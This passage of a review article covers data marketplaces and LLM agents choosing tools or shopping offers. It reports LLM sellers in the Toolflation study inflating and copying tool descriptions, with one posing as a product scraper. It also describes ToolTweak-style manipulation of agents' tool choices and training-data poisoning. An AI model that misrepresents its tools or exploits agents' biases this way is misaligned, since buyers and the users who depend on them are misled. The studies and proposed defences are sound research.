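Samples help buyers judge data if the buyer or the marketplace picks them. If 5% of the records in a large dataset are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one faulty record, but a sample the seller picked may contain none. Even a random sample won't show whether the data will improve the buyer's model, which may have learned the same things from other sources. Reputation is a weak check because a fault is hard to trace to its seller once a model has trained on thousands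 of sources.

The image library Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares part of the revenue with contributors according to how much each supplied (Chaimanowong, 2026, *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*). Paying by volume could reward people who upload AI-made images in bulk unless those images can be reliably detected. Individually negotiated licenses tend to leave out independent creators. The European Union has considered a statutory license, which would grant permission by law instead of through negotiation.

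### Paying only for better predictions

A marketplace can avoid Arrow's problem by testing the data on the buyer's behalf. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a design in which shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors, and a logistics company wants to forecast demand. The company submits its past demand and bids an amount for each percentage point of added accuracy. The marketplace trains a model on the shops' data, measures the improvement in accuracy and charges only for that improvement. The company receives the predictions but never sees the shops' data.

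A buyer might bid less than the improvement is worth to it. To discourage this, the marketplace adds noise to the data when a bid is below its price. Suppose the price is $100 per point, the full data adds 10 points, and the gain shrinks in proportion to a lower bid. The payment rule, which Agarwal and colleagues take from the economist Roger Myerson, then charges half the bid times the gain. A company that values a point at $80 does best by bidding $80:

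| Bid per point | Accuracy gained | Worth to the company | Payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 6 points | $480 | $180 | $300 |
| $80 | 8 points | $640 | $320 | $320 |
| $100 | 10 points | $800 | $500 | $300 |

The design assumes that buyers submit their real prediction task. It also treats data quality as fixed, since the shops sell counts they already collect. It therefore does not show whether the payments would lead anyone to collect better data.

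### Sellers who list their data twice

The marketplace still has to divide the money among the sellers. It could pay each seller for the accuracy that would be lost without its data, but this method fails when sellers' data overlap. If two sellers hold the same information, removing either one's data doesn't reduce accuracy, so both would get zero.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It imagines the sellers arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each seller its average contribution on arrival. For *n* sellers, seller *i* gets

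φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs through every group of the other sellers, |S| is the number of sellers in the group, and v is the value of a group's data. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sellers in S arrive before *i*.

If sellers A and B hold the same information, worth 1 in total, whoever arrives first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each is first in half of the possible orders of arrival, so each gets 1/2. If A lists its data a second time under another name, each of the three listings comes first in a third of the orders, so A collects 2/3 and B gets 1/3, even though the buyer's predictions are no better than before.

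To deter copying, Agarwal and colleagues multiply each listing's Shapley value by exp(−λ × its total similarity to the other listings), where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the discount. If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, each additional identical listing halves the payment. This is the smallest λ that satisfies their general condition for deterring copies.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers other rules, including the Banzhaf value, which averages a seller's contribution over all groups of the others with equal weight. The three rules divide the payment of 1 as follows:

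| Rule | Listings | A gets | B gets | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | One each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley | A lists twice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley with discount | One each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley with discount | A lists twice | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Banzhaf | One each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | A lists twice | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The discount makes copying unprofitable, but it also halves the income of two honest sellers who happen to hold the same data. If their data overlap only partly, with a similarity of 0.5, each loses about 29% of its Shapley payment. Agarwal and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it encourages sellers to offer something unique. But the discount could also drive away a hospital whose records resemble another hospital's, even if a second set of patients would make the predictions more reliable.

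Agarwal and colleagues prove that a marketplace with anonymous sellers cannot both pay out all the money and remove the gain from copying. If three listings are identical, the marketplace cannot tell whether they come from two sellers or three. If it splits all the money equally among them, a seller who owns two gets two-thirds. Checking identities would therefore help honest sellers more than a better payment formula.

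The discount also lets one seller sabotage another, as Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) point out in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*. In the table, A loses 1/12 by copying, while B loses 1/6. A may find this worthwhile if the two are rivals elsewhere. Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's income without losing any of its own.

Falconer and colleagues propose a different way for the market to estimate what a subset of the data would be worth on its own. The usual method guesses the missing data from the data that are present, which gives a copy credit for information it duplicates. Their method credits data only for their direct effect on the prediction. They prove that copying is not profitable under this rule and apply it to wind power forecasts. But they also want the market to pay out everything it takes in and to reward equal contributions equally, and when the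 copies are exact, those two conditions alone give A its 2/3. The protection against copying presumably depends on the forecasting model relying on the original rather than the copy.

Their design gives sellers a reason to report their true data but assumes that the buyer is honest about what accuracy is worth, a problem that Agarwal and colleagues' payment rule addresses. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes payments that prevent copying in a market whose participants train models together. Each seller in that market must also have its own prediction problem, which would exclude a newspaper that only wants to sell its archive.

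All these methods require a lot of computation for large AI models. An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of every possible group of sellers, and twenty sellers form more than a million groups. Random sampling greatly reduces the number of groups to evaluate, but evaluating each one often means retraining the model. Chaimanowong therefore considers the approach practical only for dividing revenue among a few major data providers.

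### Paying creators to keep working

Dividing revenue fairly may still leave too little to keep people producing. Wu and colleagues model this problem for a search engine that shows AI Overviews. Several creators compete for one query. Each chooses how much effort, *x*, to put into a page, and the search engine ranks the pages by effort. A page's clicks equal *x* times *p*, the chance that a user looks at its position. Clicks bring revenue, and each additional unit of effort is more costly than the last.

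Leaving rivals aside, suppose a creator puts effort *x* into a page with visibility *p*, earning *xp* from clicks at a cost of *x*². The best effort is then *p*/2. If an AI Overview cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.4, effort falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and clicks fall from 0.32 to 0.08. Halving the page's visibility reduces its clicks by three quarters because the creator also halves their effort.

The search engine can respond by citing pages in the overview, which raises *p*, or by paying creators for effort. Wu and colleagues prove that when all creators face the same costs, the most profitable payment is usually the same rate per unit of effort for every page except the lowest-ranked, which gets nothing. They also propose a citation rule that gives all pages but the last the same expected gain in visibility. With the best payments, this rule always earns the search engine more than an overview without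 citations.

They ran an experiment with real users to estimate the visibility of each position and used the results in the model. Overviews without these incentives lowered the search engine's long-term profit, while citations and payments raised it across a range of realistic settings. Martinez accepts the framing of citations as part of what motivates creators but stresses that the conclusions depend on the model.

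Two of its assumptions are especially favorable. The search engine observes effort perfectly, so nobody gains rank by GEO or other tricks. Its revenue rises and falls with user welfare, which gives it a reason to pay creators that a dominant search engine might not have. Citations may also be a weak incentive in practice. Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely clicked cited sources and were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview.

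Chaimanowong studies a platform where creators can use AI themselves. Each creator can either make an item by hand to suit one particular taste, at a cost, or use a free AI model that produces a random item. All creators have equal access to the AI. Its items are as good as handmade ones, and the platform cannot tell them apart. They differ only in which tastes they suit, and an item earns less when many others suit the same taste.

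AI-made content appears in every equilibrium of this model, whatever the platform pays. If every creator worked by hand, those whose items earned least could switch to AI, expect to earn at least as much from a random item, and save the cost of making one by hand. A platform that cannot tell how an item was made cannot withhold that gain.

Payment can still increase the amount of handmade work. Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue passes a threshold, which needs no AI detector. The bonus mostly reaches items for tastes that the AI serves poorly. In one example, half the audience has such a taste, and making an item by hand costs 0.15:

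| Share of AI items serving that half | Handmade work without a bonus | Most profitable bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Some | About 0.09 |
| 15% | None | About 0.095 |
| 20% | None | None |

Once the AI serves the neglected half of the audience moderately well, the platform earns more by letting human work disappear, even though that half remains underserved.

The case for paying a bonus is stronger over time. In a simulation of ten periods, each new AI model trained on the platform's content from the previous period. Without a bonus, the content drifted toward a middle taste that few people had. The best bonus tested raised total profit by about 8%. But the simulated platform kept 90% of revenue, while Chaimanowong gives 30% to 45% as typical for platforms such as YouTube. A platform with a smaller share would collect less of the extra revenue from a bonus.

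In both models, the company pays only as much as its own profit justifies. In *AI and the Collapse of the www*, Chan (2026) argues that an AI platform that ignores part of the benefit of future content will send too few visitors to websites. Content that is costly to produce may then stop sustaining itself, even if every page is truthful and every answer accurate. Lost visits also remove evidence about which sources people find useful, which weakens ordinary search and pushes more people toward AI. Chan therefore proposes royalties to make up for the lost visitors, along with audits of where information comes from. A fee for each crawl could replace some of the income, but it would not show whether readers found the page useful.

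## Tool sellers who write their own descriptions

An agent that needs a tool, such as a weather service or a program that looks up prices, often has only the seller's description to go on, whereas a data marketplace can test a dataset before the buyer pays for it. The agent finds tools in a registry, a directory in which each provider writes the listing for its own tool. It reads the listings and calls one tool, whose provider gains the traffic or the fee. Many registries cover tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI applications. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), descriptions of MCP tools often misrepresent or omit important parts of what the tools do.

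Providers can now have an LLM write these descriptions and revise them as sales rise and fall. Another model then uses the descriptions to choose which provider gets paid.

### Ten tools and one instruction

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market out of real tools to see whether such sellers exaggerate when nobody asks them to. They took ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data, each from a different vendor, from the online store Apify. Most are scrapers, programs that collect data from web pages. The ten Amazon tools are all advertised as sources of Amazon data, but they do different jobs. Two collect full product details, others cover only search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

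Tang and colleagues wrote 360 questions for each platform by combining 30 products or accounts with 12 fields, such as price or number of followers. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four tools could answer none. A buyer who chose at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram, while one who always chose the best tool for each question would succeed 98% and 94% of the time.

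The first round used the vendors' own descriptions. Each of the 19 later rounds had two steps:

1. **Sellers rewrite.** The LLM selling each tool received the vendor's description, the tool's input requirements and one real output record. It also saw all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its instructions gave it the objective of being selected more often, and let it replace its description or keep it. They mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration.
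2. **Buyers choose.** An agent received one question and the ten descriptions, each at most 300 characters long, and called one tool. Every question had its own session, with the tools in a new random order.

The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Five models served as sellers, and the ten sellers in each market all used the same model. Pairing each buyer with each seller model on two platforms made 20 markets.

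### Unsupported claims and inaccurate ones

In all 20 markets, the descriptions came to claim more fields than the vendors' originals had. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation, by analogy with monetary inflation. To test honesty, they count a claim as unsupported if the field is missing from the output record the seller saw. To test accuracy, they count it as overclaimed if the tool returns the field for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts.

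An honest seller can still write an inaccurate description. Suppose the sample record includes a bestseller rank, but the tool finds ranks for only 10 of the 30 products. The sample record supports the seller's claim that the tool provides bestseller ranks, but most buyers who rely on that claim won't get a rank.

For four of the seller models, most mistakes were overclaimed fields. On Amazon, the vendors' descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields. Descriptions written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged between 0.9 and 1.6, but unsupported claims hardly increased. Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions averaged 5.6 overclaimed fields, and about half of the fields in a description were missing from the record the model had seen.

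A copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash also did the counting. This is probably a minor weakness, because the copy only had to mark which of 12 fields a short text mentioned, and Claude Opus 5 made the same decision in at least 97% of a random sample.

### Who lost customers and who lost answers

The table shows averages over the last five rounds. Success is the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer, and the ranges cover the two buyers:

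| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon: share of the most capable tool | Amazon: buyers' success | Instagram: share of the most capable tool | Instagram: buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (first round) | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
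| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. When DeepSeek wrote the Amazon descriptions, the most capable tool lost two thirds of its customers, but they went to other tools that could also answer their questions. In most of the markets without Gemini sellers, buyers did better than they had with the vendors' text, because descriptions that name specific fields make it easier to match a tool to a question.

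The averages don't show some large differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, Claude Code ended up choosing the best tool 90% of the time, while Codex chose it 8% of the time. A vendor's income may therefore depend on which agent its customers use.

Under Gemini, the buyers' average success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than random choice, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until the texts were nearly interchangeable. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with a sentence copied from the same product scraper. Unable to tell the tools apart, buyers chose the first one in a randomly ordered list for 61% to 79% of questions.

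The database of seller contacts made sales by copying the descriptions of product scrapers. It could answer none of the 360 questions, and no buyer chose it in the first few rounds, when its description was roughly accurate. In round four, its Gemini seller began describing it as a product scraper, and Claude Code chose it ten times. The seller went back to describing a contact database in rounds eight and fourteen, and both times sales stopped until it copied the product scrapers again. In its best round, the tool was chosen 53 times. When the other four models were the sellers, it ended the run with an honest description and no sales to Claude Code.

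Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and that nobody can check. When every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its tool can do, theory predicts that all of them will make whatever claims sell, and that buyers will learn nothing from those claims. The Gemini markets came close to this. Sellers in the other markets had the same incentives, so only the restraint of their models protected buyers.

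That restraint depends partly on instructions. In shorter runs on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools return. In the second half of these runs, buyers succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When the prompt instead said that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected, buyers succeeded 30% of the time. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions and picks its model. The owner of the contact database would have had good reason to leave out the sentence about honesty, and merchants in another simulated market invented product features even when told to be honest.

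### A market without prices or reputations

Tang and colleagues told buyers that all the tools cost the same, and hid the vendors' names and the number of earlier sales, so any change in what buyers chose had to come from the descriptions. This also removed much of what would normally punish sellers for false descriptions. An agent that asks for a price and gets a list of sellers' phone numbers can tell at once that something went wrong, so with ratings or a record of failures, the contact database could not have kept selling for long. The fall to 30% is therefore better evidence of what happens when buyers have only descriptions to go on than of what would happen in a store with reviews.

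Reputation would help only if it were based on results. A count of earlier sales would have made the contact database look better after each successful round. Agents also tend to start each task in a new session, and an agent with no memory of past failures can repeat the same mistake every day.

The experiment removed another safeguard by hiding each tool's input requirements. The contact database searches by category and country, so a buyer that saw its inputs might have noticed that it had nowhere to enter a product. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found that models do notice missing inputs. When a request to send an email also asked for a copy to a second person, all five models tested chose the only tool with an input for copies, even when it was listed second.

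It is also unclear what one exaggerating seller would gain among honest ones, since all the sellers in each market used the same model. A lone impostor might win more than each of ten impostors sharing the same buyers. But the honest descriptions would remain distinct, so buyers would have less need to choose by position.

### Praise and limits that are too small

The sellers in *Toolflation* could change both their tone and their factual claims. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested tone alone. In each test, Wang offered a model two tools that did the same job and added uncheckable praise to one tool's description, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". The four kinds of praise were superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of good outcomes. The core studies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

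With all four kinds together, nano chose the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative. A provider that spends money on a more precise forecast may therefore gain no more calls than one that adds the word "ideal" to its description.

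Praise also led the models to tools that could not do the job, but only when the problem was a number. If a tool covered only the United States and the user asked about Nairobi, neither model ever chose it, however much praise it had. When a numeric limit was too small, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from zero to 21%. The table shows nano's results for four tasks:

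| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of its rival | Chose the inadequate tool, no praise | Chose it, with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 500 people | 0% | 20% |

Nano may have struggled with the file because it had to compare megabytes with gigabytes, but there were too few tasks to establish the cause. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data, so that result needs to be tested on new data. The main results are also provisional until independent raters confirm that the phrases of praise contain no factual claims.

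Results from two small models choosing between two tools are a narrow basis for conclusions about current agents, but an earlier exploratory study by Wang found an effect in the same direction in all five models it tested. DeepSeek-V3 chose the tool with sales-heavy text 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 68% of the time, although that text was also longer and hinted at extra abilities. A more capable model may well learn to ignore praise and compare the numbers. But it still couldn't tell from a description that a listed field doesn't exist, and the Gemini sellers fooled much stronger buyers by listing such fields.

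Wang's figures also explain why providers would add praise that helps nobody. Like the owners of the two web pages that shared 100 visits, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If two equally good tools share 100 calls and only one has praise, nano's measured preference gives it 96. If both have praise, they get 50 each again. In general, for *N* equal tools, universal praise is an equilibrium as long as its cost, as a share of the value of all calls, is below

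(κ − 1)(N − 1) / (N[κ(N − 1) + 1])

where κ is the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen over an unpraised rival, about 23 for nano. A line of praise costs almost nothing, so everyone will write it.

### First on the list

When two listings were identical, both of Wang's models chose the first tool about 86% of the time, which put it about 72 percentage points ahead of the second. Li and colleagues found a stronger effect in one task, placing an order. When two tools differed only in their names, each of five models chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

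Position bias varies more in direction than in size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time in Wang's exploratory study, but always chose the first in Li and colleagues' order-placing tests when only names or descriptions differed. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so a registry can't rely on a correction for a model's position bias in one setting to work in another.

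Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, compared position with loyalty to particular tools. They gave seven models ten kinds of task, each with five interchangeable tools, and moved every tool through every position. Their measure of bias is the share of choices that would have to move for all five to come out even:

δ = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> |P<sub>i</sub> − 1/K|

where P<sub>i</sub> is the share of tool *i*, or of position *i*, and *K* is the number of tools. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4. Averaged over tools and positions, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. When a model had a clear favorite, position mattered little, and when it had none, position usually decided.

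Most of the models also favored the same tools. If one model rarely picks a provider's tool, most of the others may rarely pick it too, even if it is as good as the competing tools.

### Other ways to win the choice

Sellers who set out to exploit these preferences can do so automatically. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had an LLM rewrite a tool's name and description up to ten times, checking after each attempt how often an agent chose it over its rivals. With five equivalent tools, the rewritten tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to 82% for DeepSeek, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 34% for Llama 3.1. Unlike the sellers in *Toolflation*, this LLM had instructions to use biased wording.

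For five of the six models, the automated rewrites did worse than a fixed block of text that called the tool the most effective one and said that OpenAI trusted it and 100,000 people used it. With Grok 3 Mini, the fixed text raised the average share to nearly 90%, compared with 51% for the automated rewrites.

The inputs a tool requires can also affect how often models call it, even if the seller adds no claims to its description. Li and colleagues examined the listings of 367,174 MCP tools and found that tools for the same job often require different inputs. The 169 tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of inputs. In controlled tests on five tasks, the form of the inputs affected selection more than the description did, and tool names had the weakest effect. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut its share to between 1% and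 10%, probably because that name suggests an ID number rather than an email address. Renaming the field "receiver" left the tool's share at 35% to 51%.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that descriptions mattered most and parameters least. The two studies are compatible, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text explaining each input but kept the inputs' structure, while Li and colleagues changed the structure and the field names. Clearer inputs can also improve a tool, since they may help an agent call it correctly. A registry would want to encourage this kind of competition.

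A model's training data can also affect which tools it chooses. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on about 3.5 million tokens (pieces of words) of text full of references to one tool, the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider could try to get the same effect by filling the web with articles about its tool, but it would need far more text to stand out in a large model's training data, and it might wait months for the next model to learn from it.

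### What a registry can do

The simplest remedy is to restrict what sellers can write in their descriptions. OpenAI's *App guidelines* ban descriptions that manipulate how a model chooses between plugins, and OpenAI tells developers to avoid words such as "best" and "official". Anthropic's *Review criteria* reject descriptions that promote products, and Anthropic forbids those that "promise undelivered features".

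A ban on praise is easy to enforce because a reviewer or a program can search for the words. It would have done little in the Gemini markets, where plain lists of fields caused the damage. A rule that descriptions must be true covers those lists, but someone has to run the tool to enforce it. Anthropic's reviewers check how a tool's server behaves, but the problem they report most often is a missing label for whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to this omission.

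A registry can also control what agents see. Wang proposes putting limits in separate fields, hiding sales text from agents until they have chosen, and shuffling the order of the list. On tasks with numeric limits, nano's correct choices rose from 49% with praise and ordinary prose to 88% with fields and no praise. The figures in between show which change did the work:

| How the listing gives the limit | No praise | Praise on the inadequate tool |
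|---|---|---|
| In prose | 84% | 49% |
| In a separate field | 88% | 75% |

Removing the praise from ordinary prose would have achieved most of the gain. Fields mainly helped when praise remained. For mini, removing the sales text made a clear difference, but adding fields did not. A registry that can make only one change should probably hide the sales text, although Wang did not test any of these changes in a full registry.

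Shuffling the list of tools is fairer to sellers because no provider can profit permanently from a place at the top, but it helps buyers much less. *Toolflation* shuffled the list for every question, and buyers still got the wrong tool most of the time once the descriptions looked alike.

Rewriting every description in a neutral style has a similar limit. In tests by Sneh and colleagues, it reduced the manipulated tool's average share from 82% to 49% for DeepSeek, but an attacker who practiced against the defense raised the share back to 60%. A neutral rewrite would also preserve a false claim about a field. Filtering out odd-looking text failed because the manipulative descriptions were, by a language model's measure, if anything more ordinary than the originals.

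How well warnings and labels work depends on the buyer's model. In Wang's exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models choose sales-heavy listings 26 to 34 points less often, but a general warning about commercial partners clearly affected only Claude. A registry serves many agents, so it cannot count on a warning or label to affect any given one.

Blankenstein and colleagues suggest having a small LLM list the tools that can do the job, then picking one of them at random instead of letting the model make the final choice. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the bias measure from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, the small LLM almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

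Picking at random among tools that are good enough gives no advantage to one that is faster or more reliable. A provider could also get two chances by listing one tool under two names, much like the data sellers who list their data twice. The small LLM judges suitability from the descriptions, so it would probably have accepted the contact database.

Only checking what tools do addresses false claims directly. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform publish its own record of which fields each tool returns. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this can work even if disclosure is voluntary. Once buyers can verify claims, sellers of good products have a reason to prove their quality, and buyers can infer the worst about sellers who disclose nothing.

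Checking simple data tools is cheap. The 600 test runs behind both markets in *Toolflation* cost $8.94. A tool that sends emails or places orders is harder to test, because the registry needs test accounts and must avoid irreversible actions. For some tools, checking that a field is filled in also doesn't show whether the answer is good.

A provider could also change its tool after passing the test. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that attaches tamper-resistant receipts to verified abilities, but a receipt shows only what the tool could do on the day of the test. *ProbeID* (2026) instead checks a tool's identity at the time of use by sending it test requests. This also helps against impostors, since an agent can find a tool that copies a rival's description as easily as it can find the rival.

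Some platforms already have records of real tool calls, which are a better source of evidence than occasional tests. Anthropic, for example, collects the data sent to tools and the responses they return. If it protects the private data in these records, it could use them to measure how often each tool returns what users ask for. A provider could not pass this check by behaving well only when it expects a test.

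## Shopping agents comparing rival sellers and platforms

An agent that needs a tool usually searches one registry, but a shopping agent can send the same request to several rival platforms, each with its own catalog, and compare their offers. People can do this too, but few have the patience to check six websites for something like a guitar cable. Whether the agent finds them a better cable depends on how much it can learn about the offers before buying.

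### What a wider search finds

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng et al., 2026) simulated a market with six platforms, using products and customer histories from Amazon. Each shopping trip had a target, an item that a real customer had rated at least four stars, and an LLM wrote a request that the target would suit. In one version, a simulated shopper entered one platform at random and saw three of its products. In the other, an agent asked all six platforms for one product each and showed the shopper the three it ranked highest. Shoppers bought the target 4.2 to 4.8 times as often when they used the agent.

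Most of that advantage comes from how the researchers built the market. Every item was on one platform and had a 10% chance of being on each of the others, and a platform that stocked the target offered it at least 80% of the time. Those rules alone give a 20% chance that a random platform offers the target, and an 87% chance that at least one of the six does. Once a platform offered the target, shoppers bought it at similar rates in both versions. The real gain should be smaller because real shoppers don't pick platforms at random. Someone who needs a guitar cable, for example, probably starts at a music store.

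Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 raised the chance that someone offered the target by 8 percentage points, but purchases of it fell by 13 points because more products competed for the three places on the shortlist. Extending the shortlist from one place to six put the target on it far more often, but mostly in the lower places, and purchases rose by only about 2 points.

### When exaggeration is free

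The shopping agent in this market has to rely partly on what the platforms say about their products. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses a mathematical model to examine when users still gain from the agent's comparison of platforms.

In the model, each item has a true value to the user, *r*, between 0 and 1. The platform reports a value *A*:

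A = r + λ(1 − r)

Here λ measures how much the platform exaggerates, as a fraction of the gap between an item's true value and 1. If an item is worth 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the platform reports 0.8. An honest platform has a λ of 0, while one with a λ of 1 reports 1 for everything it sells. Exaggerating costs nothing and leaves the item unchanged.

The agent usually picks the item with the highest report, with some randomness. A platform gains whenever the agent picks its item, and gains more if the item is good. If all the other platforms report 1, the maximum, a platform that reports less gets less than an equal share of the purchases, so it has no reason to lower its report. Universal exaggeration is therefore a Nash equilibrium. All the reports are then identical, so the agent chooses at random, and the user gets the average quality of all the platforms, which may be well below that of the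 platform they used before.

Zheng and colleagues give the agent a credibility record for each platform, which it subtracts from that platform's reports. The record starts at zero. After each purchase, the agent learns what the item was really worth and updates the record:

new record = old record + η(A − r − old record)

The learning rate, η, sets how quickly the record changes with new evidence. If η is 0.2 and the platform keeps reporting 0.8 for items worth 0.6, the record is 0.04 after one purchase and 0.13 after five, at which point the agent treats a report of 0.8 as 0.67. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount does little harm in the long run, because the agent learns how much to subtract.

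### How much the records protect users

The records cannot correct for platforms the user has never bought from, and they lag behind platforms that keep changing how much they exaggerate. Both problems appear in the guarantee that Zheng and colleagues prove:

U − B ≥ G − min{1, nΨ/T + δ/(2ν)}

*U* is the average value users get by comparing *n* platforms over *T* purchases each, and *B* is what they would have gotten by staying with their original platform. *G* is what they would gain if every report were accurate. Ψ is the cost of checking one platform, δ is the most that a platform's overstatement can vary, and ν measures the randomness in the agent's choices.

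Users are sure to benefit if accurate comparison would gain them more than they lose in total from checking the platforms and from being misled when exaggeration varies. The loss from checking shrinks as purchases accumulate, but the loss from being misled does not.

With η at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, Ψ is about 13.4. For 16 platforms, the loss from checking is then about 0.21 after 1,000 purchases. If a platform's overstatement can vary by 0.2, the second loss alone reaches 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

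The guarantee is very conservative. In one simulated market with 16 platforms, it applied only after 1,465 purchases, but users were already ahead by the 128th. Even 128 purchases is a lot for products people rarely buy, such as guitars.

### Twenty platforms and ten purchases

Early losses can be large. Suppose a user's original platform always supplies items worth 0.5, and the agent adds 19 others. One of these supplies items worth 1, and the other 18 supply worthless items. All 20 platforms report a value of 1, and η is 1, so a single purchase fully reveals a platform's exaggeration.

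Zheng and colleagues prove that the average value over the first *n*/2 purchases is at most 2(1 + *c*)/*n*, where *c* is the value of the original platform. Here, *n* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, so the average over the first ten purchases is at most 0.15, compared with 0.5 for a user who stayed on the original platform.

The agent picks its first platform at random from 20, so its first purchase is worth 1.5 / 20 = 0.075 on average. Ten purchases can expose at most ten of the 18 worthless platforms. The untested ones still have a score of 1, so they tie with the best platform even after the agent has found it.

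A sensible agent would stay with the best platform after finding it. If it tried platforms in random order until then, it would average about 0.29 over ten purchases and take 19 purchases to catch up with the user who never left. The agent should also remember what the original platform was worth, but the model starts every record at zero, even for a platform the user already knows.

### Do the records work?

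Zheng and colleagues simulated 128 users who each made 4,096 purchases from 16 platforms that learned by trial and error how much to exaggerate. With artificial products, users without records did 0.039 worse than on their original platform, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with records did 0.048 better, although about a third of them still did worse.

Another test grouped 2,048 musical-instrument products from Amazon into virtual catalogs. An item's value was how closely it matched a request based on the user's past purchases. Records cut users' average loss, compared with their original platform, from 0.014 to 0.008, but about two thirds of users still did worse. The uncertainty range for the smaller loss was from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.0004, which narrowly includes zero.

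Even with accurate reports, users would have been 0.007 worse off, so exaggeration was not the main reason for the loss. The platforms' best offers differed so little that users lost more from the agent's random mistakes than they gained from the wider choice. Making the agent's choices less random turned the loss into a gain of 0.006, though that could also be due to chance.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured value. When they predicted it from customers' ratings instead, users gained 0.009, and the range of uncertainty excluded zero. Neither measure is a good guide to satisfaction. The match scores had little or no positive relationship with the ratings people gave, and the rating model predicted those ratings no better than a model that ignored individual tastes. The records did better than uncorrected reports under both measures, but it is still unclear whether these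 users should have left their original platform.

Hong and colleagues tested a written form of the same idea. A third of their platforms exaggerated in confident, one-sided language without inventing facts, and these platforms took 73% to 78% of the top places on the shortlist. When the agent kept notes on whether each platform's earlier claims had held up, their share of those places fell to between 36% and 41%, and purchases of the target rose by about 6 percentage points.

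The notes recorded whether a platform's claims were accurate, rather than whether its products were good. For example, one platform recommended a speaker but warned that it was made for bass and might not sound like a guitar speaker. The buyer returned it for that reason, but the platform kept its good record because its warning had been accurate.

Sharing notes among users helps with the slow start. In the first 50 rounds, exaggerating platforms took 57% of the top places when each user's agent kept its own notes, and 39% when all the agents shared them. The difference had nearly disappeared after 200 rounds, and sharing did not increase purchases of the target overall. A real sharing scheme would need to keep out fake notes. The platforms in this test never changed their style, which made the agents' job easier than it would be with sellers that behave well for a while and then exaggerate.

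### How agents pick an offer

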